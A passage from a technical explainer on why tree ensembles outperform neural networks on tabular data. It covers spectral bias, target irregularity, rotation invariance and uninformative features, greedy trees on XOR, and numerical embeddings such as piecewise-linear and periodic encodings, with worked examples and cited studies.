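dr₁/dt = −(r₁ + 0.9·r₂)

dr₂/dt = −(0.9·r₁ + r₂)

Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the errors shrinks at a rate of 1.9, while subtracting them shows that the difference shrinks at a rate of only 0.1. The difference therefore takes 19 times as long to fall to 10% of its starting value, and is still at 89% when the sum gets there. The network can correct the sum with a slowly varying function, because both predictions move the same way. To correct the difference, it has to move the predictions at two neighbouring points in opposite directions, which is slow because they share weights.

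With more rows, the influences of the rows on one another form a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error that shrink independently, each at a rate given by its eigenvalue. Zheng, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Signals*, write the network's prediction after training time t as

f_t(x) = Σ_k (1 − e^(−λ_k·t)) · b_k · φ_k(x)

Here φ_k is a pattern, b_k is the amount of it in the target, and λ_k is its eigenvalue. Low-frequency patterns typically have large eigenvalues, so their factor (1 − e^(−λ_k·t)) approaches 1 early. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) likewise defines spectral bias as the error decaying faster at lower frequencies.

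The formula assumes that the influences stay constant during training, which is roughly true only for very wide networks. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), two groups proved the bias in 2019 for wide two-layer networks with evenly distributed inputs, and later work extended the proofs to unevenly distributed inputs.

Rahaman and colleagues give another reason, which doesn't assume a wide network. A ReLU network with one input is a continuous function made of straight pieces, so the amplitudes of its component waves fall at least as fast as 1/k² at high frequencies k. The amplitudes for a jump fall only as 1/k. A network can stay close to the jump's amplitudes up to a high frequency only if some of its pieces are very steep. Steep pieces require large weights, which gradient descent builds up gradually.

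Learning rapid variation late can also be useful. In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten digits apart after adding a wave to the training targets as noise. A slow wave worsened predictions on new images, but a fast wave hardly affected the best validation score, because the network learned the digits before the noise. Spectral bias therefore helps when the rapid variation in a table is noise and hurts when it is signal. If a table contains both, stopping training early enough to avoid fitting the noise also means missing the rapid signal.

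### One jump, fitted by a tree and by a network

Suppose a benefit pays nothing before age 65 and 200 a month from then on, and the table records age in whole years. A tree can fit this with one split, at 64.5. Boosting with a learning rate of 0.5 predicts a difference of 100 between the two sides after the first tree, 150 after the second and 175 after the third. The predicted jump is at the right age from the first tree, and later trees change only its size.

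A network can represent the same rule with two ReLU units:

200 · [ReLU(age − 64) − ReLU(age − 65)]

This function is zero up to 64, rises in a straight line to 200 at 65, and stays there. Ages in the table are whole numbers, so it is exactly right for every possible row. The network can therefore express the jump, but it may have trouble learning it. If preprocessing rescales ages from the range 0 to 100 to the range 0 to 1, the ramp is only 0.01 wide and has to be 100 times as steep as a line that rises from 0 to 200 over the whole range.

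A sine decomposition shows how slowly such a slope can develop. A function that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1 at regular intervals equals

(4/π) · (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)

Each term adds 4/π, or about 1.27, to the slope at the jump. The first term alone gives a gentle wave, and the first five together have a slope of 6.4. Suppose, for illustration, that the eigenvalue for frequency k is 1/k². The network then learns half the amplitude of the wave with frequency 1 by time 0.7, frequency 9 by time 56, and frequency 99 by time 6,800. Making the edge twice as steep takes about four times as much training. The network gets the levels on either side roughly right early on and then slowly sharpens the edge, whereas boosting starts with a sharp edge and corrects the levels.

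A single blurred edge reduces accuracy only slightly. If the network's ramp runs from age 63 to 67, its predictions are wrong only for people of about those ages. Smoothing can explain a large gap in accuracy only if the target has many jumps, or has jumps where many of the rows lie.

### The smoothing experiment

To find out whether real tables have such targets, Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the targets of the training rows and trained the models on the result. They used the classification datasets with numerical features from their benchmark. Because smoothing works poorly with many features, they kept only the five most important ones in each dataset. They replaced the target of each training row i with a weighted average over all training rows j:

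new yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · yⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2ℓ²)

The distance dᵢⱼ between two rows is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between the features. The width ℓ determines how far the averaging reaches. At ℓ = 0.1, a row 0.1 standard deviations away counts 61% as much as the row itself, and a row 0.3 away counts about 1%. At ℓ = 0, the targets are unchanged.

At small smoothing widths, the accuracy of the tree-based models fell markedly, while that of the networks barely changed. The test rows kept their original targets, so if the fine variation in the training targets had been pure noise, averaging it away should not have hurt test accuracy. The trees must therefore have learned some fine detail that also held in the test set. The simplest explanation for the networks' steady accuracy is that they had learned little of this detail.

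However, averaging removes noise as well as detail. The networks' accuracy might have stayed the same because cleaner targets helped them about as much as losing useful detail hurt them. The trees might have done worse partly because step functions fit the smoothed targets poorly.

The experiment also does not show what kind of detail the trees were using. Averaging over neighbours in all five features at once blurs a threshold in one column along with any other fine structure. Because the tables had only five features each, the experiment cannot show how much of the gap on the full tables comes from irregularity. Repeating it on artificial tables with known noise and a known number of jumps would help separate these effects.

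The hyperparameter searches in the same study provide weaker support. Deeper trees tended to predict better, even in boosted ensembles, and the researchers link this to irregular patterns. But deeper trees also capture interactions among more features, which could explain the benefit just as well.

### Smooth and additive targets, where single trees struggle

The bias of trees is a disadvantage when the target is smooth. To approximate y = x between 0 and 1, a tree has to use a step function. With L equal steps, the root mean squared error is 1/(L·√12), so a tree needs 29 leaves to reduce the error to 0.01, while a linear model can fit the line exactly with two parameters.

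The number of leaves a single tree needs grows quickly as more features each add their own effect. Dividing each of ten features into two intervals takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, and dividing each into three takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Each leaf then has few rows for estimating its mean.

Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, worked out how much this slows learning. The argument is easiest to follow for a target that is the sum of s features, each between 0 and 1. Dividing each feature into m intervals leaves a squared error of about s/(12m²), because the target still varies within each leaf. If there are n rows and the noise has variance σ², each leaf mean comes from about n/mˢ rows, which adds an error of σ²·mˢ/n. More intervals reduce the first error and increase the second. The best compromise makes m grow as n^(1/(s+2)), and the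 total error then falls only as

n^(−2/(s+2))

Halving the error takes 64 times as many rows with ten relevant features and 2,048 times as many with 20. For additive targets, the best methods can reach a rate of about n^(−2/3), so halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many rows.

Tan and colleagues proved that no single tree that predicts leaf means can beat the slower rate on smooth additive targets, even with the best possible splits. The proof assumes that one set of data determines the splits and another determines the leaf means. The slower rate comes from the leaf means rather than from greedy splitting. Each mean uses only the rows in its leaf, although the effect of income in one leaf also holds in the others.

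They also ran simulations with 50 features, of which 10 or 20 mattered. With more data, the error of single trees fell at nearly the rate in the theorem. Random forests improved much faster, though more slowly than the best possible method.

They did not test boosting, which avoids much of the problem. A sum of single-split trees is itself additive, so it can fit a separate step function to each feature. Giving each of ten features 29 steps takes 280 splits, whereas a single tree would need 29¹⁰ leaves, or about 420 trillion. Boosted trees still predict in steps, but hundreds of small steps can follow a smooth curve closely. Their success on a table is therefore not evidence that its target function is irregular.

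### How irregular are real tables?

The hypothesis also requires the targets of real tables to be irregular. In *An Inductive Bias for Tabular Deep Learning* (2023), Beyazit, Kozaczuk and colleagues tried to measure this directly with a Fourier transform for unevenly spaced data. The transform multiplies the targets by a wave and averages over the rows, so the result is large when the targets rise and fall in step with the wave. They found that tabular datasets tend to have more energy at high frequencies than image datasets.

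But the result depends heavily on how the features are scaled. The table below shows the high-frequency energy of eight datasets and a network's accuracy on them. The developers first scaled each feature to a unit range, then replaced its values with their ranks.

| Dataset | Energy, unit range | Energy, ranks | Accuracy, unit range | Accuracy, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBooNE | 16.24 | 0.34 | 90.8% | 95.0% |
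| bankMarketing | 2.01 | 0.74 | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| albert | 1.74 | 0.17 | 66.4% | 66.2% |
| phoneme | 1.66 | 0.44 | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| california | 1.50 | 0.30 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| electricity | 1.46 | 0.18 | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| house | 1.31 | 0.11 | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| MagicTelescope | 0.13 | 0.07 | 87.8% | 87.9% |

Ranking the features lowered the energy of every dataset, in one case by a factor of 48, although it does not change how a tree can divide the training rows. Irregularity measured this way therefore depends on both the table and its scaling.

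Lower energy went with higher accuracy across the datasets and three scaling methods (rank correlation about −0.7). But the gain was large only for MiniBooNE, and ranking also limits extreme values, which can help training for other reasons. Scaling cannot fully explain the trees' lead, because Grinsztajn and colleagues had already given every feature a normal distribution before training their networks, and the trees still won.

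*MultiTab* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, tests whether trees do better against networks on irregular datasets. It tuned 13 models on 196 datasets and measured the share of each target's energy at high frequencies. It classed datasets with a share below 25% as regular and those with a share above 95% as irregular. Its error score runs from 0 for the best model on a dataset to 1 for the worst.

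| Model | 38 regular datasets | 43 irregular datasets |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.199 | 0.309 |
| LightGBM | 0.312 | 0.341 |
| CatBoost | 0.406 | 0.366 |
| Random forest | 0.573 | 0.388 |
| MLP | 0.395 | 0.497 |
| ModernNCA | 0.194 | 0.272 |

If the hypothesis is right, trees should gain on the MLP as irregularity increases. Three of the four tree ensembles did. LightGBM's lead almost doubled, while CatBoost and the random forest moved from behind the MLP to ahead of it. XGBoost's lead stayed nearly the same, at 0.196 on regular datasets and 0.188 on irregular ones.

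ModernNCA, a network that predicts from the targets of similar training rows, had the lowest average error in both groups, though it was not significantly ahead of the boosted trees. Irregular targets may therefore be a problem for plain MLPs but not for every network.

The score compares models only with one another, so it cannot establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that irregular tables are harder for all of them. The two groups of tables may also differ in size or type of task, and CatBoost scored much worse in classification than in regression, possibly because the researchers tuned classifiers for accuracy but scored them on log-loss.

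*Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) compares models on continuous targets and on discrete ones, such as ratings or counts. Across 55 regression datasets, a model built from smooth bumps had an average rank of 2.88 on the continuous targets and 4.23 on the discrete ones. A tree with smooth curves in its leaves had the best average rank on the discrete targets, 2.77. This comparison doesn't test the effect of irregular target functions, because a discrete target can still have a smooth target function. Satisfaction scores, for example, are whole numbers, but the average score can rise smoothly with income.

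The hypothesis can also be tested by making rapid variation easier for a network to learn. Dragoi and colleagues did this on Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark, either by passing the features through sine and cosine functions or by treating label-like numbers as categories. With these inputs, an MLP and a convolutional network overtook XGBoost on the classification tasks, but XGBoost stayed ahead on regression tasks with categorical features. The gains fit the hypothesis, but the new inputs change more than the network's smoothness. In *MultiTab*, an MLP with periodic inputs also lost about as much ground on irregular datasets as the plain MLP did.

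### Smooth predictions can match trees on small tables

The strongest evidence that irregularity is not decisive comes from a pretrained network biased towards smooth functions. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the first model of that name, describes the functions the model learns as rather smooth, because its synthetic prior favours simple explanations. On 30 small datasets, the model's mean ROC AUC was 0.894, while boosted trees scored between 0.884 and 0.891 with up to an hour of tuning per dataset and split. These differences are within the margin of error, so the result is best treated as a tie. A bias towards smooth functions evidently does little harm on small tables, perhaps because they have too few rows to distinguish fine detail from noise.

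More rows make fine detail easier to identify, so a good learner should fit more of it. Zheng and colleagues compared how a later version of TabPFN and ordinary MLPs respond to more data, but they used one-dimensional signals as targets, so the results may not carry over to tables with many features. TabPFN also favoured low frequencies, but it recovered higher ones with more training points. The MLPs' learning speeds depend on a set of eigenvalues, whose relative sizes were almost the same with 64, 512 and 4,096 points. More data therefore did not help the MLPs learn rapid variation any faster relative to slow variation.

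## Why do uninformative features hurt a network more than a tree?

An uninformative feature hurts a plain network more than a tree because the network has to learn to ignore it, whereas a tree uses only the columns that offer a good split. An MLP starts training with random weights on all columns, and gradient descent doesn't favor a single column over a mixture of several. Theorems show that a learner without that preference can need far more rows than a tree when only a few features matter. But most of the tables used to study this had few columns, so the weakness probably explains only part of trees' lead in 2022.

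### Removing and adding features

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested this on the same datasets as in their smoothing experiment, but started from all the features. They used a random forest to rank each dataset's features by importance, then removed the least important first. A boosted-tree model lost little accuracy even when half the features were gone.

The removed features might still have been informative if the remaining ones repeated the same information. To check this, the researchers trained boosted trees on the removed features alone. Accuracy was very low with the bottom 20% of features and still quite low with the bottom 50%, so most of the removed features carried little information about the target.

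Another experiment compared trees with two networks. The Resnet is an MLP with connections that skip layers, and the FT-Transformer turns each feature into its own vector before combining the vectors. Removing the least important features narrowed the gap between the Resnet and the other models, while adding columns of random numbers widened it.

Adding columns is a cleaner test than removing them, because the new columns had no relation to the target or to the other features, so only the amount of irrelevant data changed. Removing features eventually takes away useful ones too, which should hurt every model. Grinsztajn and colleagues argue that the Resnet gained enough from losing the useless columns to offset that loss.

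A tree uses a column only if it gives the best split, and a useless column rarely does when there are many rows. If a column is unrelated to the target, a split at a fixed threshold removes on average about 1/(n − 1) of the squared error in a group of n rows. That is 0.1% with 1,000 rows but 11% with ten, so chance splits are mainly a risk in small groups. Trying many thresholds raises these figures somewhat, but limits on depth and leaf size prevent most splits of small groups. An MLP instead gives every column weights from the start, and each useless column adds a small error to the predictions.

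### Rotating the table

A rotation replaces the columns with weighted mixtures of them and keeps all distances between rows the same. Suppose a table has two columns, age and income, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives two new columns:

a = (age − income) / √2

b = (age + income) / √2

The rotation loses no information, since age equals (a + b)/√2. But a rule that depended on age alone now depends on the sum of two columns. A tree could apply the original rule with one split. After the rotation, it has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits on a and b.

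Grinsztajn and colleagues rescaled the features as usual, then applied the same random rotation to the training and test rows. The Resnet's accuracy stayed the same, while that of the trees and the FT-Transformer fell. This reversed the ranking, putting the Resnet first, the FT-Transformer second and the trees last. When the researchers removed the less important half of the features before rotating, the trees and the FT-Transformer lost less accuracy. This fits the idea that rotation hurts these models by mixing uninformative features into informative ones.

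The reversal happened entirely because some models got worse. The original columns improve the trees' performance by more than their lead over the Resnet, but this does not show that the Resnet would catch up if it could use those columns as well as a tree does.

### Why an MLP cannot tell a table from its rotation

The Resnet's steady accuracy follows from a property that Ng (2004) defined in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. A learning algorithm is rotation-invariant if, for every training set S, test row x and rotation M,

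prediction for x after training on S = prediction for Mx after training on MS

Here MS is the training set with every row rotated by M and the targets unchanged. If training involves chance, the two predictions only need to have the same probability distribution.

A small example shows why an MLP has this property. If a row is (3, 1) and a unit in the first layer has weights (0.2, 0.5), the unit's weighted sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A 90-degree rotation turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁), so the row becomes (−1, 3). If the weights turn with it, they become (−0.5, 0.2), and the sum is again 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the rest of the network receives the same number.

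Training preserves this match. The derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's weights is the row multiplied by a number. That number depends on the row only through such sums, so it is the same in both cases. If a training step adds 0.1 times the row to the weights, the original weights become (0.5, 0.6) and the rotated ones become (−0.6, 0.5), which is the first pair turned by 90 degrees. The same holds at every later step, so the two networks always make the same predictions.

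In practice, nobody rotates the starting weights along with the table. But if each weight is an independent draw from the same normal distribution centred on zero, a unit's weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the rotated starting weights are as likely as the original ones. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020) prove the general case in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*. Their proof requires that every unit in the first layer receives every feature, that the starting weights have this symmetry, and that gradient descent trains the first layer. The later layers can have almost any form, because they receive the data only through the first layer's weighted sums.

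### One relevant feature among many

Ng proved that for any rotation-invariant learner, there is a table with a simple rule that the learner needs many rows to learn. The label is "yes" if the first feature is above a threshold and "no" otherwise, without any noise. With d features, the learner needs a number of rows at least proportional to d/ε to have more than a 99% chance of reaching an error rate of ε or lower. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles this minimum, even though only one feature matters.

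The proof starts from a known result about linear classifiers, which divide the feature space with a flat boundary and answer "yes" on one side. For any learner, some problem of this kind takes at least about d/ε rows. The boundary in that problem usually depends on a mixture of all columns. Ng rotates the table until the direction that determines the label lines up with the first column. Although the label now depends only on a threshold in that column, a rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions as before, so it still needs about d/ε rows.

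A search over single features needs far fewer rows. Suppose the target copies one of d yes-or-no columns, and the others are random and unrelated to it. A wrong column matches the target on all n rows with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the chance that at least one wrong column does is below d/2ⁿ. With 1,000 columns and 20 rows, this bound is about 0.1%. With a million columns, 30 rows keep it at about 0.1%. The number of rows needed grows with the logarithm of d, so a thousand times as many columns requires only ten more rows.

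Thresholds only slightly increase the number of rows needed to make a false match unlikely. A numerical column with 20 different values can be split at a threshold in 21 ways, which multiplies the number of possible false matches by 21. Five more rows are enough to bring the chance of a false match back to about 0.1%.

Ng also compared two versions of logistic regression, a linear classifier that predicts probabilities. One penalizes the sum of the squared weights (L2), and the other penalizes the sum of their absolute values (L1). Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which leaves the sum of squares at 1 but raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41. The L2 version is therefore rotation-invariant, while the L1 version favours weights concentrated on a few columns.

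With 100 training rows and one relevant feature, the L2 version's error quickly approached 50% as Ng added irrelevant features. The L1 version's error was still very low with 1,000 features. Both versions use the same linear formula, so the difference comes from the penalty alone, and a model doesn't need to be a tree to cope with useless columns.

### When rows outnumber features

Ng's worst-case theorem guarantees only that some difficult table exists for each learner. In 2020, Warmuth and colleagues constructed a specific one, with d rows and d columns of 1s and −1s, whose rows are at right angles to one another and whose target is one of the columns. After seeing k rows, any rotation-invariant learner has an average squared error of at least 1 − k/d over all d rows, compared with 1 for always guessing zero.

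Rotating the table can leave each row with a single nonzero entry, in a column no other row uses. The training rows then contain no information about the columns used by the other rows, so zero is the best guess for every unseen target. After training on 50 rows, a learner with 100 features still has an error of at least 0.5.

However, this bound falls to zero once the learner has trained on as many rows as there are columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues only used datasets with more than ten rows per column, so the bound cannot explain their results.

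Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) closed this gap in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*. They added noise with variance σ² to a target that equals one of the features, and they assumed that the distribution of the rows looks the same in every direction. With m = n/d rows per feature, the squared error of a rotation-invariant learner exceeds the unavoidable noise by at least

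((d − 1)/d) · σ² / (σ² + m)

With many rows per feature, this is close to σ²·(d − 1)/n.

The proof uses the fact that a rotation-invariant learner has the same average error on every rotated version of the problem, so it can't do better than the best possible learner does on a version chosen at random. That best learner has to consider every mixture of columns as a possible target, and noisy data can rule them out only gradually.

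Classification has the same problem even without errors in the data. A loan table records whether each applicant repaid, but not the probability that they would. If the table contained the true probabilities and had more rows than features, a simple linear network could recover the rule exactly. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with yes-or-no outcomes, any rotation-invariant learner has an excess risk (log-loss above the lowest possible) of at least order (d − 1)/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of rows.

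### Weights written as products

Replacing each weight wᵢ with a product of two trainable numbers, uᵢ·vᵢ, avoids this problem. The resulting "spindly" network can express exactly the same functions, but gradient descent now changes each weight at a rate proportional to its current size. If all weights start small, those on useful columns grow faster and faster while the others hardly move.

Suppose one column determines the target, with a true weight of 1, and 99 others are useless. Because of noise, the weights that fit the training rows best are 1 for the useful column and 0.1 for each of the others. Ordinary weights start at zero and all cover the same fraction of the distance to these values in the same time. Product weights start at 0.01. The table shows both kinds of weights at the point where the useful one reaches 0.9, along with the sum of squared errors across all 100 weights.

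| | Useful weight | Each useless weight | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.81 |
| Product weights | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

Stopping the ordinary training earlier helps only a little. The sum never falls below about 0.5, because stopping early also leaves the useful weight too small. Product weights also depend on stopping in time, because with further training they reach the same final values as ordinary weights, and the sum rises to 0.99 for both.

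Ghosh and colleagues give an excess risk of order s·log(d)/n for this network when s of the d features are relevant. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and s = 1, the two expressions are

- (d − 1)/n = 99/10,000 = 0.0099 for rotation-invariant learners
- s·log(d)/n = 4.6/10,000 = 0.00046 for the spindly network

The ratio is about 21, but both expressions leave out constant factors that could make it larger or smaller.

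The smaller figure is also less certain than the larger one, because the bound on the errors in the weights contains a term that does not shrink with more rows. The theorem therefore does not establish that the risk keeps falling at this rate. The 2024 bound by Warmuth and colleagues for regression with a similar learner has a comparable term, but that term is negligible with 100 features. In simulations with 1,000 rows and 50 features, five of them relevant, Ghosh and colleagues found that the spindly network did predict better than one with ordinary weights when training of each was stopped at its best point.

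The bounds for rotation-invariant learners assume that the rows look alike in every direction, which is not true of any real table. Age and income are correlated, for example, and a learner could in principle use known correlations to work out how someone had rotated the table. Warmuth and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary networks do anything like this. They trained networks with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. An ordinary network and one with product weights in its first layer both classified 85% of the test images correctly. When the researchers doubled the number of features by adding random pixels, the network with product weights stayed at 85%, while the ordinary one fell to 71% and gave the random pixels almost as much weight as the real ones.

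### How much of the gap can this explain?

The bounds predict a large handicap only when a table has many columns and few of them matter. The 15 numerical classification datasets of Grinsztajn and colleagues have between 5 and 54 features, with a median of 11. If five of 11 features are relevant, d − 1 is 10 and s·log(d) is about 12, so the bounds show no advantage for a learner that uses the axes. Adding 100 random columns would raise these figures to 110 and about 24.

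The theory therefore fits the experiment with added columns better than it fits the original gap. However, its bounds concern linear rules, and useless columns may hurt a network more when the rule is complicated. Removing such columns from real tables narrowed the gap, which suggests that they do matter there. But the removal experiment didn't separate the effect of rotation invariance from other reasons a network might do better with fewer columns.

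### Does breaking the symmetry help?

Removing rotation invariance may be necessary for a network to match trees on some tables, but it was not enough in the tests by Grinsztajn and colleagues. The FT-Transformer is not rotation invariant, because it processes each feature separately before combining them. Its accuracy fell when the data was rotated, and useless columns hurt it less than they hurt the Resnet. It still lost to the trees on the original tables, which suggests that rotation invariance was not the main problem.

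The researchers also point out that several quite different embeddings of numerical features improve networks, and suggest that they help mainly by breaking the symmetry. That is plausible, but an embedding also changes which functions a network learns easily, so the improvement could have other causes.

Standard preprocessing rescales each column to the same spread, which depends on which columns the table has, so rescaling and training together are not strictly rotation-invariant. In the rotation experiment, the researchers rescaled the features before rotating them, so the training itself remained rotation-invariant. Ordinary rescaling offers little protection from useless columns because it does not identify the relevant ones. If all columns are independent and have the same normal distribution, a rotated table has the same spreads as the original, and rescaling changes almost nothing.

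The optimizer can also break the rotational symmetry. The proof for MLPs assumes plain gradient descent, but Adam, a very common variant, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose plain gradient descent would move the weights of a useful and a useless column in the proportion 3 to 0.1. On its first step, Adam moves both by the same amount. If we rotate the two columns by 45 degrees, the proportion becomes 2.05 to 2.19, and Adam again moves both weights equally. But when we rotate that step back to the original axes, it changes only the useful column's weight, so Adam's training steps on the same data depend on the choice of axes.

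Evidence from language models suggests that this effect is large enough to notice. A transformer's layers pass information along in a long list of numbers. In theory, no position in that list should have a special meaning, yet a few hold extremely large values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters. They changed the normalization step so that it no longer depended on the axes, and the large values remained. They also trained models with random rotations between the layers, and these performed as well as the original, which is evidence against rounding errors as the cause.

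That left Adam as the most likely cause, although the researchers called this conclusion provisional. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes a direct way to see how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If you rotate a network's parameters before training and reverse the rotation afterward, plain gradient descent gives the same model as ordinary training, but Adam gives a different one.

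Adam's sensitivity to the axes may bias training toward the wrong solutions when a table has few relevant features. Warmuth and colleagues calculated how the weights of a linear model change under Adagrad, a related optimizer that also adjusts the step for each weight. The weights moved away from solutions that use few columns, and the model learned the noise before the signal. They report the same tendency for Adam, but whether it carries over to networks with hidden layers is an open question. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) tries to explain Adam's success by its sensitivity to the axes, so this property may well be useful in other settings.

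### XOR, where trees fail

Splitting on one column at a time can make a tree miss features that are useful only in combination. Suppose two independent features each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and the target is their product, x₁·x₂, which is the XOR function in another notation. Among rows with x₁ = 1, half the targets are 1 and half are −1, and the same is true for x₁ = −1. Splitting on x₁ therefore gains nothing, and the same holds for x₂. Splitting on one and then the other would predict the target perfectly, but a greedy search chooses each split by its immediate gain, so it has no basis for choosing the first.

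*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) shows that when the data has d independent, evenly balanced yes-or-no features, the number of rows a greedy tree needs to learn XOR grows exponentially with d. Random forests and other ensembles of greedily grown trees have the same problem.

The tree's splits are close to random until it happens to pick a relevant feature. A tree grown on 10,000 rows can halve them only about 13 times on the way to a leaf. If it picks 13 of 100 features at random, it has only a 24% chance of including at least one of the two relevant ones. Raising that chance to 75% takes 50 splits, which would require about 2⁵⁰ rows, or roughly a quadrillion.

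The paper also identifies which targets greedy trees can learn. Any function of such features is a sum of products of features. A greedy tree needs these products to form a staircase, an order in which each product adds at most one new feature. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a staircase because the last product adds only x₃, while x₁x₂ has none because it introduces two features at once. When the staircase exists and the coefficients do not happen to cancel, the number of rows a tree needs grows only logarithmically with d, though that number doubles with each additional relevant feature.

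Small steps in the staircase help only if there are enough rows to detect them. If the first term of the example is 0.01·x₁ instead of x₁, a greedy tree needs on the order of 10,000 rows before it can use that step. These limits come entirely from the greedy search. An exact search for the best whole tree, if feasible, would need only about log(d) rows, even for XOR.

Networks do much better on this problem. Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer can learn XOR from about d rows, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof covers gradient descent on small random batches of fresh rows, with both layers training at once. At first the units change almost independently, and some pick up the two relevant features. These units then gain larger weights in the second layer, which makes them grow faster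 than the rest. No rotation-invariant learner can learn XOR from far fewer than d rows.

The table compares how the number of rows needed grows with d when only a few features are relevant. The entry for networks on staircase targets comes from earlier work on very wide networks trained with very small steps, which Tan and colleagues cite.

| Target | Greedy trees | Networks trained by gradient descent |
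|---|---|---|
| Staircase, such as a single relevant feature | log(d) | d |
| XOR | exponential in d | d, with extra logarithmic factors |

Irrelevant features thus hurt a network about equally in both cases, while they hurt a tree either very little or severely. The tree's weakness seldom matters in practice because exact XOR is rare in real tables. If x₁ equals 1 in 60% of rows instead of 50%, the average of x₁·x₂ is 0.2 when x₂ = 1 and −0.2 when x₂ = −1, so a split on x₂ already helps. The success of trees on real tables suggests that most relevant features have some visible effect of their own.

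### Columns without natural axes

When a table includes photographs or text, a common approach is to run each item through a pretrained network that turns it into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. No single number in the list has a meaning of its own, as age or income does. A tabular foundation model can use these numbers as extra columns, usually after principal component analysis has replaced them with a smaller set of weighted sums, ordered by how much they vary from row to row.

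A random rotation can improve predictions for such columns. Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RoFE* on 24 image tasks and 20 text tasks. They randomly rotated the mixtures, left the ordinary table columns unchanged, and averaged the predictions over four rotations. On the image tasks, with one image encoder and no other columns, TabICLv2's ROC AUC (on a 0 to 100 scale) changed as follows.

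| Labelled rows per class | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| 25 | 72.0 | 74.8 |
| 50 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| 500 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| All | 84.3 | 84.3 |

Three versions of TabPFN also improved when labelled rows were scarce. A rotation-invariant model's predictions would not have changed, so these pretrained networks depend on the orientation of the feature axes.

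This happens because the models rescale their inputs. Suppose one mixture of features has a standard deviation of 10 and contains most of the useful information, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and is mostly noise. TabICLv2 rescales both to 1, which makes the noise as prominent as the signal. Rotating the two columns by 45 degrees first gives each a standard deviation of about 7.1. Rescaling then divides both by the same number, which preserves the relative distances between rows.

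When few rows are labelled, rescaling can remove all the information in the distances between them, even without a rotation. If the analysis keeps every direction in which these rows differ, they all end up exactly the same distance from one another, whatever the images show.

Equal distances are only part of the explanation, however. Qiao and colleagues also tried using a single scale for all columns instead of rescaling each one separately, which preserves the distances with or without a rotation. The rotated version still scored 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on the image tasks. They conclude that the model uses the information better when it appears as correlations between columns than as differences in their spread.

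## Can a network trained from scratch be made to match trees?

Networks trained from scratch can now match boosted trees on most tables of moderate size. RealMLP and TabM do so with tuning and ensembling, and neither works like a tree. Both are MLPs with changes to their inputs, weights and training. Each change tests an explanation of why plain MLPs did worse, and if adding a missing inductive bias closes the gap, that supports the explanation. But most of the changes have more than one effect, which makes it hard to tell which effect closed the gap.

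### A separate embedding for each number

A numerical embedding replaces a single number with a list of numbers before the network mixes the columns. Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022), in *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, tried two main kinds. Piecewise-linear encoding divides a feature's range into bins with edges b₀, b₁, …, b_T and gives each bin one component:

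e_t = 0 if x lies below the bin, 1 if x lies above it, and (x − b_{t−1}) / (b_t − b_{t−1}) if x lies inside it

Suppose the edges for age are 20, 64, 65 and 90. Age 70 lies above the first two bins and a fifth of the way through the last, so it becomes (1, 1, 0.2). Ages 64 and 65 become (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). A weight of 200 on the middle component reproduces a benefit of 200 that starts at 65, and the network has no steep slope to learn. This works only because the middle bin is narrow. A weighted sum of the components is continuous in age, so a single edge at 64.5 would allow a bend there but not a jump.

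The bin edges can be quantiles, which put equal numbers of rows in each bin. They can also come from a small decision tree fitted to predict the target from that column alone, with each leaf as a bin.

Periodic encoding passes the number through waves of different frequencies:

f(x) = [sin(2πc₁x), …, sin(2πc_k x), cos(2πc₁x), …, cos(2πc_k x)]

If preprocessing rescales age 70 to 0.7 and the coefficients are 1 and 5, the result is (−0.95, 0, −0.31, −1). Ages 64 and 65 are only 0.01 apart after rescaling, but the cosine with coefficient 5 falls from 0.31 to 0 between them, so the network can fit a sharp change at 65 with much smaller weights. Training adjusts the coefficients. The best version also adds a linear layer and a ReLU for each feature.

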